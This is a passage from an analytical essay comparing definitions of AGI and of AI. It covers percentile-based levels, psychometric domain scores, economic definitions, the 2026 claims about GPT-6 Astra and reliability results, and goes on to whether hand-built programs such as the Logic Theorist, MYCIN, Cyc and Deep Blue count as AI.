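|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing small jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
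| 4: Exceptional | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None yet (this would be superintelligence) |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, so a system's written English is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. For a general rating, a system must reach the standard on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics, and so rated them Emerging AGI. They say Competent AGI best fits many earlier ideas of AGI.

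They decline to specify what share of tasks counts as "most". They expect it to be very high but below 100 per cent, because individual people fail at some tasks and are still generally intelligent. They also leave the choice of tasks to others, so there is no agreed list that a system could pass to qualify as human-level. An examiner can still show that a system falls short by finding something that people can typically do and it cannot.

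One principle in "Levels of AGI" is to judge capabilities and ignore the processes behind them, but the paper's table does not quite follow it. A calculator outperforms everyone at arithmetic, so by performance alone it should count as superhuman narrow AI, yet the table lists it as not AI. SHRDLU, which also runs on hand-written rules, is one level higher. Some unstated condition excludes the calculator, and the levels rank only systems that meet it. This does little harm to the scheme as a measure of progress, but it means the scheme cannot serve as a definition of AI.

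Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, which runs from no AI through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to fully autonomous agent. Greater ability makes the later roles possible but doesn't require anyone to use them. For example, a company could own an AGI and use it only to summarise documents on request.

### Tests borrowed from psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a "well-educated adult", using tasks taken from the tests that psychologists give to people. It relies on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the product of a century of statistical research into which test results tend to go together. The theory divides thinking into broad abilities, such as visual processing, and many narrower ones, such as quickly scanning a complex picture. The paper groups these abilities into ten domains, each worth ten percentage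 points of the total score.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

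A total score of 100 means AGI. Each domain is worth at most ten points, so exceptional ability in one cannot make up for a weakness in another. A system that proves new theorems, for example, earns no more for mathematics than GPT-5 did for school algebra and calculus. The tasks are often easy for people, such as saying what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete or recalling the gist of a story.

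The total still serves as both a measure of progress and a definition of AGI. When it measures progress, a gain in one ability can make up for a deficit in another. GPT-5 could have risen from 57 to 90 while still scoring zero for storing long-term memories, which in effect means failing to learn from experience. The definition doesn't allow this, because AGI requires every point. Many intelligent people would fall short of a full score. A blind mathematician, for example, would lose most of the ten points for visual processing, though nobody would doubt her general intelligence.

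Burnell and colleagues, also at DeepMind, think that earlier efforts, including this one, cover too little of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. Their framework has ten faculties, eight of them basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

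A tester would first give the system many unpublished tasks for each faculty, which an independent party has checked. A large sample of people would then do the same tasks under the same conditions. The result is a profile showing, for each faculty, what percentage of the sample the system beats. Burnell and colleagues describe three of the many possible profiles, without naming any of them as the threshold for AGI:

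- The system is below the human median in at least one faculty, and will probably struggle with some real-world work.
- It is above the median in all ten.
- It is at the 99th percentile in all ten, and so matches almost anyone in the sample. A stricter test would require it to match the best person on every faculty, but it is difficult to say how uncertain an estimate of a maximum is.

The sample is meant to represent all adults with at least an upper secondary education, whereas Levels of AGI uses skilled adults. Few people with a secondary education can program, so software could reach the 99th percentile of the general sample at programming and still be worse than the median programmer. The two frameworks can therefore give the same performance quite different percentiles, even though they come from the same company and Shane Legg and Meredith Ringel Morris co-wrote both.

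### Paid work as the standard

In OpenAI's charter, AGI means highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues like that this definition doesn't depend on how a system works and that it offers economic value as a possible measure. They also point out that some signs of intelligence, such as emotional understanding, have no clear price, and that law or custom might keep a system from doing a job it is able to do. They put the charter's threshold at roughly Exceptional AGI, two levels above Competent.

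In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, objects that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. AI can also change which work counts. If software translates documents for almost nothing, people will spend less on translation, so it will become a smaller part of economically valuable work just as machines master it.

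An economic definition suits someone who wants to know about jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately measure human-level AI rather than what they call "economy-level AI". The economy draws on the specialised know-how of millions of people, and even a well-educated adult has only a small part of it. A machine could therefore match any one person's general abilities and still be unable to do most jobs, just as a bright school-leaver can't yet do them.

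### How one system passes and fails

If a system beats 95 per cent of people in eight of ten domains but only 10 per cent in the other two, its average percentile is (8 × 95 + 2 × 10) ÷ 10 = 78.

| Rule for human level | The system's result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 50 | 78 | Passes |
| At or above the median in more than half of the domains | 80% of domains | Passes |
| At or above the median in at least 90% of the domains | 80% of domains | Fails |
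| At or above the median in every domain | Lowest result is 10 | Fails |

Levels of AGI would rate this system as an Expert if each domain counts as a task and "most" means more than half, because the system is above the 90th percentile on eight of the ten tasks. It has the weakest of the three profiles on the cognitive framework.

Averaging across abilities lets a surplus of one make up for a shortage of another. That is reasonable for an employer who can give the system only work that suits it. Requiring human-level performance in every domain assumes that a job needs those abilities together. A legal assistant that drafts brilliantly but can't remember yesterday's instructions may be useless for running a case.

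The strictest rule requires more than an ordinary person can do, though. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only 1 person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share is larger, but most people are below average at something. A system that passed would be better rounded than the typical person that "human-level" seems to refer to.

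### The case that human level has been reached

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current AI systems have reached human-level intelligence. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. As quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary but think it is enough to have clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. We credit other people with general intelligence because of how they talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues see no reason to judge machines differently. They say current language models perform comparably to experts, which is more than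 we ask of any individual person.

Chen and colleagues spend much of the comment answering objections. They argue that language models don't need bodies to be intelligent, since people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio. They also argue that models don't need goals of their own, since an oracle that answered only when asked could still be intelligent. They acknowledge that models make things up, but note that people also misremember with confidence.

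On Daily Nous, most of the philosophers who discussed Chen and colleagues' comment were unpersuaded. Daniel Story pointed out that it defines general intelligence by what humans can do, but then dismisses the demand for physical abilities as human-centred. The objection is fair, but Chen and colleagues could easily meet it by excluding physical skills from the start, as Hendrycks and colleagues do.

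Tim Maudlin objects that performance is not sufficient for intelligence. An enormous look-up table with a stored reply to every possible question could pass any typed test, yet no one would think it intelligent. "Performs at human level" and "is intelligent" are therefore separate claims, and *Nature*'s commentators need the second. The example does not count against the first claim, since the table performs perfectly well by hypothesis. Maudlin adds that when we judge a person by their answers, we already know that a human brain produced them, and that this knowledge properly affects what we conclude. This point counts against both claims because, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel noted of IQ tests, a result that indicates broad ability in a person need not indicate it in a machine.

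In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus makes a related complaint that benchmarks measure particular capabilities under controlled conditions. He co-wrote the Hendrycks definition, and success on some of its domains would not be enough for him either.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a looser claim at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report in which Brockman described AGI as a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when asked whether this was a formal declaration, as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, then said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society observes that neither of them named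 a definition or a test.

Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, connects the announcement with the charter's definition. Astra does paid work. In OpenAI's demonstration, Fried reports, it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while handling other errands. But a handful of jobs is far less than most economically valuable work, and a demonstration does not show how often the system gets those jobs wrong. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, called Astra's result meaningful progress but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

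### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in November, is close to Walsh's test. It put 544 easy questions to 18 recent models. In one question, the model must count the coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four, an original and three close variants. Each model answered every question six times, without tools.

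The reliability score for a family estimates the chance of sixteen correct answers in a row, four to each question, which is a severe standard. If a model answers a question correctly in five runs out of six, only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four runs avoid the mistake, so the score for that question falls to one third. The family's score is the product of its four question scores. The three scores in this table correspond to peak, ordinary and reliable performance.

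| | Right at least once in 16 tries | Right on a single try | Right 16 times out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 100% | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 100% | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 100% | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| One person | Not measured | 90.8% | Not measured |

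The five best models score 96 to 98 per cent on a single try and average 86 per cent when they have to be right every time. If each answer had an independent 3 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of sixteen correct answers would be about 61 per cent. The models do better than that because their mistakes cluster on certain questions. In one family of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused very few errors.

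Kelly and colleagues compare these failures with two results in mathematics. One is AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The other is a reported formalization, in the proof-checking language Lean, of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Few mathematicians could contribute to either. On the Levels of AGI scale, results like these are far above the 99th percentile of skilled adults, at least for the combination of models, tools and people that produced them.

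The exam only partly supports the view that AI is superhuman at mathematics and subhuman at simple visual tasks such as looking at mugs. On a single try, the best models beat the average human rater, who got 90.8 per cent of the original questions right, even though the selection of questions favoured people. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of several models had failed it in development and at least three out of four people had solved the original in its family. Before they applied the second filter, people averaged 80.3 per cent.

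Nobody measured people's reliability by the same standard. As a rough guide, someone with a 90.8 per cent chance of answering each of four related questions correctly, who always gave the same answer to the same question, would get all four in a family right about 68 per cent of the time (0.908⁴). The real figure could be higher, because some people are more careful than others, so errors are concentrated among the less careful. The exam shows that the best models are less dependable than a single-try score suggests, which matters for automated work that runs thousands of times. It does not show that they are less dependable than a person working through the same questions with pencil and paper.

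The differences in kind between the models and people are more telling. Errors of visual perception account for 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers. Longer reasoning helps much less with pictures than with symbols. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its reliability fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 on vision. People were most accurate on vision and least accurate on the mathematical tasks. Across 19 kinds of question, human and model accuracy correlated at −0.64, so the models tended to do worse on the kinds that people found easier. Maudlin is right, at least for these questions, that we cannot infer from a machine's successes what we would infer from a person's.

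### What the definitions give for late 2026

Today's systems fare best under the definition in Levels of AGI. If "most" means more than half, the best models probably match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks that people do at a computer, and Competent AGI seems a fair rating. If "most" means nine tasks in ten, that rating becomes doubtful. This assessment is based on scattered tests. A proper benchmark would also have to cover learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but Burnell and colleagues found in March 2026 that good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition were largely missing.

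Today's systems probably still fail the Hendrycks definition, since one weak domain is enough to fail it. The published total scores are for models from 2023 and 2025, and the newest systems would surely score higher than GPT-5's 57 per cent. Humanity's First Exam suggests that visual processing has improved a good deal but is still unreliable in most of the newest systems. It does not test long-term memory.

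DeepMind's cognitive framework has not yet produced a verdict on today's systems, because the profiles that Burnell and colleagues published describe hypothetical ones. Applying the definition in OpenAI's charter would require a survey of work and a decision about whether physical jobs count. If they do, today's systems clearly fall short. Morris and colleagues suspect that OpenAI did not mean to include physical jobs, because it closed its robotics division in 2021. If those jobs are excluded, the answer depends on how well agents do whole jobs unsupervised, which Astra's launch did not settle.

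### Whether anyone can settle the dispute

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" is a "sociological comparison", not a formal property. People differ in ability, education and access to tools, so there is no standard human to compare with. Like Goldfeder and colleagues, Majumdar denies that people are general problem solvers.

Majumdar's alternative makes AGI relative to a set of tasks, a distribution μ that determines how often each task comes up, a performance measure Π and a budget B of time, memory, tools and other resources. The simplest score for a system A is its average performance over tasks τ drawn from that distribution:

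G(A) = E[Π(τ, A; B)], with τ drawn from μ

A stricter version is the highest score that the system reaches on all but a fraction δ of the tasks. In the example with ten equally common domains, eight at 95 and two at 10, the average is again 78. The stricter score is 95 if we tolerate failure on 20 per cent of tasks (δ = 0.2), but drops to 10 if we tolerate only 10 per cent.

The same example illustrates one of Majumdar's theorems, that a tiny change in the distribution of tasks can stop a system from qualifying as an AGI. With δ = 0.2, the score falls from 95 to 10 when the two weak domains come up 21 per cent of the time instead of 20, even though the system hasn't changed. This is a good argument against treating AGI as a line that a system crosses once and for all, and it is strongest for uneven systems, which all current ones are.

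This argument is weaker against the phrase "human-level". A relative standard can still be tested, as driving examiners do every day when they assess fitness to drive, which depends on a country's roads and traffic laws. A sociological comparison becomes measurable once someone specifies the people, tasks and conditions, as Burnell and colleagues try to do. People are not fully general, so "human-level" and "general" mean different things, but either can still be a useful standard. Majumdar also proves that no computable procedure can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is an AGI. Similar limits apply to nearly every question about what programs do, yet programmers still learn a great deal by testing them.

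Aguilera Briones doubts that more test results will end the disagreement, because rival definitions differ on what counts as an achievement. Aguilera Briones proposes a procedure for choosing between them, which is to score each definition on five criteria for use as a public standard, then ask who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can check it, and who may revise it.

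As a test case, Aguilera Briones examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported it. Definitions based on DeepMind's levels, human psychometrics and efficiency in learning new skills did not. Economic definitions could not settle the question without evidence that AI was replacing labour. The claim uses Hendrycks and colleagues' standard of a well-educated adult but omits their requirement to match that adult in every domain.

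One person chose the definitions, scored them and ran the trial, so nobody yet knows whether a second judge would agree. The evidence also dates from 2024 and 2025. The verdict on learning new skills relied on an earlier ARC-AGI test, where the best competition entry of 2025 solved 24 per cent of the problems. Astra's results on the newer ARC-AGI-3 might well change that verdict. The procedure is meant to give new answers when the evidence changes.

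The questions about authority are the most useful. OpenAI wrote the charter's definition, built Astra, sells it and made the announcement. Reaching AGI once had consequences under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Brockman says the term no longer triggers anything in a contract, but Siegler and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both regard it as a marketing term. Brockman may still be right about Astra, but a customer or regulator who had to act on the claim would want someone else to apply the test, and that would require a clearer definition than "gray, fuzzy thing".

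## Does software built without machine learning count as AI?

Much of the appeal of defining AI as software built with machine learning is that it is usually easier to find out how developers built a program than to agree on how clever it is. People disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra has reached human level, for example, but nobody disputes that OpenAI built it with machine learning. But this definition excludes some of the most famous programs in the history of AI. Several of them did learn a little, so whether they qualify depends on how they worked.

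### Two early programs, one of which learned a good deal

The Logic Theorist looked for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) explain in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* that the program mostly worked backward from the theorem it was trying to prove. To prove "p implies p", for instance, it found the theorem "p implies (p or p)" in its memory. It then needed only "(p or p) implies p", which is an axiom. A quick similarity test shortened the search by limiting substitutions to about a tenth of the theorems it had. Given the first 52 theorems of *Principia*'s second chapter in order, it proved 38, about half of them in under a minute each.

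Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote all of these methods by hand, but the program also stored each theorem it proved. It proved Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds with the earlier theorems in memory, failed without them, and took fifteen minutes when given just one of them as a hint. Newell and colleagues counted this as learning, which they defined as any more or less lasting change in the response to the same stimulus, though they called the program "primarily a performance machine". *LT Revisited*, a later comparison of several versions, classes the original method as rote learning. This is a very modest kind of learning, and a definition of machine learning that includes storing results would also cover a web browser that saves copies of pages.

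Arthur Samuel's program for checkers (English draughts) learned far more. It looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach, assuming that the opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for the program. The score was a sum of numerical features, such as mobility, each multiplied by a weight. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes two ways of improving the program.

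In one, Samuel fixed the weights and had the program store positions along with their scores. Each score came from searching three moves ahead, so when the program reached a stored position at the end of a new three-move search, it was in effect looking six moves ahead. With about 53,000 positions stored, the program played the opening very well and was a better-than-average novice overall.

In the other, the program adjusted its own weights by playing as two opponents, Alpha and Beta. After each move, Alpha compared its earlier score for a position with the score from a longer look ahead. If the earlier score had been too low, Alpha gave more weight to the features that had counted in its favour. Beta kept the same weights for a whole game and took over Alpha's if Alpha won. When Alpha had lost about three times, the program drastically changed Alpha's weights in case Alpha was stuck. Samuel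 reported that after eight to ten hours of machine play, a program could play better than the person who wrote it.

Even so, much of this program was Samuel's own work. It used 16 features at a time from a list of 38 that he had supplied, because he had found no satisfactory way for it to generate its own. He also programmed it to count being ahead in pieces as good, and if he had programmed the opposite, it would have learned to lose.

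### Expert systems, Cyc and Deep Blue

*Expert systems* apply rules that programmers have collected from specialists. MYCIN, written at Stanford in the 1970s, used about 500 of them to advise on blood infections and meningitis. One rule was roughly that if a microbe turned up in a normally sterile part of the body and had probably entered through the gut, there was evidence of strength 0.7 that it was the bacterium *Bacteroides*. When two rules with strengths x and y supported the same conclusion, the program combined them as x + y(1 − x), so 0.7 and 0.4 gave 0.82. The strengths came from doctors' judgement, and MYCIN never revised them. It still performed well in a 1979 test on ten meningitis cases. Specialists who did not know which advice came from the program found 65 per cent of its recommendations acceptable, compared with 62.5 per cent for the best of five Stanford faculty members.

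Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984, is an attempt to do the same for common sense. Its staff have spent decades entering and correcting everyday knowledge by hand, in a formal language from which a program can draw conclusions. In 2001, Sutton gave "a canary is a kind of bird" as a typical entry in such databases.

Deep Blue relied mainly on search. In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) attribute its success to chess chips working in parallel, rules for searching promising lines more deeply, and a complex function for scoring positions. It had 480 chips (Hsu, 1999, *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*), which together examined about 200 million positions a second.

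People designed most of Deep Blue's evaluation function and set most of its weights. The Science History Institute's *Thinking Machines* credits the rating system to Joel Benjamin, the grandmaster who worked with IBM. Some of the tuning was automated. IBM's Gerald Tesauro fitted some king-safety weights to grandmasters' games, and another program used statistics from some 700,000 games to favour particular opening moves. Campbell and colleagues list this use of a game database among the reasons for Deep Blue's success. Deep Blue therefore used some machine learning, but it would be odd to say that a few fitted weights made it AI.

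Three months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a program called Logistello beat the world Othello champion, Takeshi Murakami, by six games to none. Logistello ran on an ordinary PC, and machine learning had tuned every part of the program used to choose moves. It also searched ahead, much as Deep Blue did. The definition by method counts Logistello as AI and Deep Blue as a borderline case at best, which is a strange distinction to draw between two programs that did such similar things.

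### The argument from cases

Machine learning does not seem to be necessary for software to count as AI. If it were, the Logic Theorist, MYCIN and Cyc would not qualify, and Deep Blue hardly would, yet these are the examples people give when they explain what AI is. The National Academies Press memoir *Allen Newell* describes the Logic Theorist as the program "usually thought of as the birth of artificial intelligence". Aalto University's course material *Milestones and AI Cycles* presents both Deep Blue and AlphaGo as milestones of AI.

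Popular Science reports that people have argued since the 1950s about whether the Logic Theorist was the first AI program. That argument is about whether the program mirrored human thinking, not how much it learned. Anyone who defines AI by method needs to explain why not learning should disqualify the older programs.

Bruno Buchberger, an Austrian mathematician, believes machine learning is the only "AI method" that didn't exist before the term "artificial intelligence". Buchberger (2021), in *Symbolic Computation in Software Science*, considers defining AI by hard problems, by brain simulation or by methods. He thinks the first definition is shallow because of the AI effect, in which people stop calling a problem AI once software can solve it, and he gives car navigation as an example. He regards brain simulation as a respectable but separate project. That leaves methods, and he regards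 graph search, automated reasoning and expert systems as ordinary algorithms that people happened to use on problems labelled AI.

The history does not really support this. Expert systems date from the 1960s and 1970s, and Newell and Simon devised the Logic Theorist in December 1955, a few months after the Dartmouth proposal. Buchberger could answer that the logic behind these programs is much older, but so is the mathematics behind machine learning. He says that learning from examples is "not radically new" and compares it with fitting a straight line to points, which astronomers were doing in the early 1800s. He also puts regression, the general name for that technique, on his list of methods that are *not* specific to AI. Old foundations therefore can't disqualify expert systems without also disqualifying machine learning. A method can also be central to a field without being new to it.

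Buchberger argues that machine learning suits problems that people can specify only by examples. Suppose someone wants a program that finds sentences in which people cooperate. They could define cooperation as "working together" or "having a common goal", but rivals can have a common goal and fight over it. Each definition seems to need further clarification, so it is easier to give the program thousands of labeled sentences. Defining AI as software for such problems would exclude AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess from the rules without any human games to copy, though it would explain why translation feels so different from payroll. Buchberger doesn't propose this definition. He considers machine learning one more mathematical method, and would like "AI" to stand for "algorithmic intelligence", meaning the human intelligence that invents algorithms.

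### Has the word moved on?

A simpler defence is that the meaning of "AI" has changed. "Computer" used to be a job title for people who did calculations, and now it means a machine. Perhaps the Logic Theorist was AI as the term was used in 1956 but would be called ordinary software today.

This demotion began early for the Logic Theorist. In the summer of 1958, the logician Hao Wang wrote a program that used a standard logical procedure. It removed the "ands", "ors" and "nots" from a formula one at a time until only letters remained, then checked whether the same letter appeared on both sides. *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (Hao Wang, 1960) reports that the program proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes, including one in about three seconds that had taken the Logic Theorist twelve minutes. His computer was faster, but not hundreds of times faster. Newell and colleagues had estimated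 that their best exhaustive alternative would need hundreds or thousands of years for such theorems, and Hao Wang replied that they had picked a particularly inefficient one. He presented his work as a new branch of applied logic, a counterpart to numerical analysis.

This episode is also a problem for definitions of AI based on level of performance. The Logic Theorist became the landmark of AI, though it was slower and had worse results than the other program, which its author presented as logic. The Logic Theorist stood out for its selective, roughly humanlike search.

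*A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence* (Haenlein and Kaplan, 2019) says that AI is "commonly defined" as a system's ability to interpret data correctly, learn from it and use what it has learned to reach goals. This is not good evidence of present usage, because the definition is Haenlein and Kaplan's own. *Artificial Intelligence: A Clarification of Misconceptions, Myths and Desired Status* (Emmert-Streib, Yli-Harja and Dehmer, 2020) quotes the definition approvingly and credits it to them. The paper also says that the methods behind AI are learning algorithms, yet its table of core methods includes expert systems.

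The usage of "AI" has certainly shifted. A company that advertises an "AI assistant" and delivers a few hundred if-then rules will disappoint its customers, and the European Commission's guidance on the AI Act excludes classical chess programs. But people who play video games still routinely call computer-controlled opponents "the AI", even when a programmer scripted every move. So at most the word now has a narrower sense alongside the older, broad one, and the narrower sense may have as much to do with what recent systems can do as with how companies build them.

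Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks the field should keep the broad sense. *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI* (Stone, 2020) is a reply to Pei Wang, whose five kinds of definition the opening section described. Stone prefers the wording of a 2016 report he helped write, which calls AI "a science and a set of computational technologies" inspired by the ways people use their nervous systems and bodies to sense, learn, reason and act, though the technologies typically work quite differently. This definition includes learning but does not require a system to do all four.

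Stone objects to using a narrow definition to dictate what "counts" as AI. Researchers need different working definitions because they study different things, and some good research starts without one. He also objects that Wang's account of AI as capability seems to limit the field to matching human performance, excluding game programs that exceed it. Adding "at least" to that account would fix the problem. But the objection does apply to Rich and Knight's textbook definition, under which a program stops being AI once it outperforms people.

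This is sensible advice for a field, but it is less useful for sorting programs, because almost any software, even payroll software, can be described as distantly inspired by human reasoning. That would not much trouble Stone, who argues that AI is not one thing and that governments should write rules for the technologies used in each sector rather than for AI as a whole. Someone applying a law that already contains the words "artificial intelligence" cannot take that approach.

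### Can programs perform well without learning?

The argument from cases concerns what the word "AI" covers. People often confuse this with the empirical question of whether anyone can build highly capable software without machine learning. Suppose a team wrote, entirely by hand, a program that could do everything GPT-6.2 Astra does. The program would refute the claim that such ability requires machine learning. It would not refute a definition that restricts AI to machine learning, but keeping that definition would mean denying that the program was AI, which hardly anyone would accept.

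Chess gives the clearest evidence because programs with and without learned parts have played each other many times. The Elo system turns results into ratings. A player rated d points above an opponent is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the points available in their games, or 64 per cent for a 100-point rating lead.

| Match | Winner's evaluation function | Loser | Winner's score | Implied lead |
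|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue v. Kasparov, 1997 (6 games) | Mostly hand-made | A person | 58% | About 58 points |
| AlphaZero v. Stockfish 8, published 2018 (1,000 games) | Learned | Hand-written evaluation | 57% | About 52 points |
| Stockfish with v. without a neural network, 2020 (60,000 fast games) | Learned | Hand-written evaluation | 63% | About 93 points |

Six games are far too few to establish a rating, but later results clearly show that hand-written programs overtook people at chess. In 2005 a chess machine called Hydra beat the English grandmaster Michael Adams by 5½ to ½. By early 2020, Stockfish, a free program written by volunteers, was rated near 3,500 on the computer lists. The highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The two scales are not strictly comparable because programs mostly play other programs, but that difference is unlikely to account for a gap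 of about 600 points.

AlphaZero started with random play and improved by playing itself, learning both to evaluate positions and to pick out moves worth examining. In its match with Stockfish it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, while examining about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. In 2020 Stockfish's developers borrowed the idea of learned evaluation, adding a small neural network to score positions, but kept their hand-written search. In early 2024 they released the first version without the hand-written evaluation.

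Learning made the best chess programs better, but programs were far stronger than human champions before Stockfish added neural networks in 2020. Its developers had already tuned many of the numbers in earlier versions automatically over a huge number of test games, using a method similar to Samuel's, so even those versions were only partly hand-built. If machine learning is what makes a program AI, Stockfish became AI either in 2020 or years earlier through this tuning, and its users had no reason to care which.

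### The bitter lesson and Cyc's record

Chess may be unusually well suited to hand-written programs. The rules are short, the computer can work out exactly what each move does, and the result is clear. Hand-written Go programs never came close to the best professionals. In translation and image recognition, learned systems have almost completely replaced hand-written rules, and no rule-based program can hold a conversation the way current chatbots do.

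Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* concludes from this history that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In his account, researchers keep writing their own knowledge into programs by hand, which helps for a while, until simpler methods that use faster computers overtake those programs. He names two methods that scale in this way, search and learning, though people often cite the essay as a case for learning alone. One of his examples is Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov mainly by searching.

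Sutton had given a reason eighteen years earlier, when he complained that AI researchers were too pleased with any system that worked. For AI, he wrote, "it matters how the system was made". He said his reason for caring about the method was ultimately practical. If people have to find and fix every error in a program's knowledge, the program can't grow beyond what a few of them can keep in their heads. Early chess programmers who wrote advice for each type of position had this problem when their rules multiplied and began to interact in unexpected ways. A program that searches can check for itself whether a move leads to a good position, but Cyc has no similar way to check the statement that birds have wings.

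Cyc's record fits the prediction well. In 1986 Lenat estimated that the project would need about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By the time he died in 2023, it had taken about 2,000 person-years, and its database held tens of millions of rules and facts. It found some paying customers but never became the general store of common sense he had wanted. Language models now answer a much wider range of everyday questions without anyone having entered the facts by hand. One project can't prove that the approach is hopeless, but Cyc is the largest attempt anyone has made, and forty years was long enough to test it fairly.

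### Learned models with hand-written checkers

Shortly before Lenat's death, he and Gary Marcus proposed pairing systems like Cyc with language models, so that the explicit rules could catch the models' mistakes. This kind of pairing already works in mathematics. AlphaGeometry, which DeepMind published in 2024, combines a language model with a hand-written program that deduces consequences from a diagram. When the program can deduce nothing more, the model suggests an extra point or line to draw, and the program tries again. On 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the program solved 14 by itself and 25 with the model's help. Later in 2024, Shiven Sinha and colleagues showed that hand-written methods could solve more than 14 without any learning. They combined the same kind of deduction with an older algebraic method and solved 21.

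AlphaProof, also from DeepMind, writes its proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language. Lean's core is a small program, written by people, that accepts a proof only if every step follows. AlphaProof's neural network proposes steps, Lean rejects the bad ones, and the network trains on the proofs that pass. After people translated the problems from the 2024 Olympiad into formal language, AlphaProof and a newer version of AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six, finishing one point short of a gold medal.

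Lean's core, which checks AlphaProof's proofs, applies fixed rules of inference without learning, as the Logic Theorist did in 1956. Without this checker, AlphaProof could not reliably distinguish proofs from plausible mistakes, either in its answers or in its training. A definition of AI based on method can still include AlphaProof because part of it learned, but it treats the checker as ordinary software, even though much of the system's ability depends on it.

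## Must a system be able to learn to be intelligent?

Lean's core applies the same rules no matter how many proofs it checks. Many people would refuse to call it intelligent because they think an intelligent system has to change with experience, however it was built. Whether they are right depends on what they mean by learning. The word has at least four senses, and systems often learn in one sense but not in another.

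- **Built by training.** Developers fitted the system to data or experience before anyone used it. The definition of AI by method requires learning in this sense.
- **Lasting change in use.** Experience after release permanently alters how the system behaves.
- **Improvement within a session.** The system does better later in a conversation or game because of what it saw earlier, and loses the gain when the session ends.
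- **Acquiring new skills.** The system becomes able to do a kind of task that it could not do before, whether or not it keeps the skill.

| | Built by training | Lasting change in use | Improvement within a session | New skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Hardly | No | No | No |
| Expert system (MYCIN) | No | No, unless people edit its rules | No | No |
| Spam filter | Yes | Some, when users mark messages as spam | No | No |
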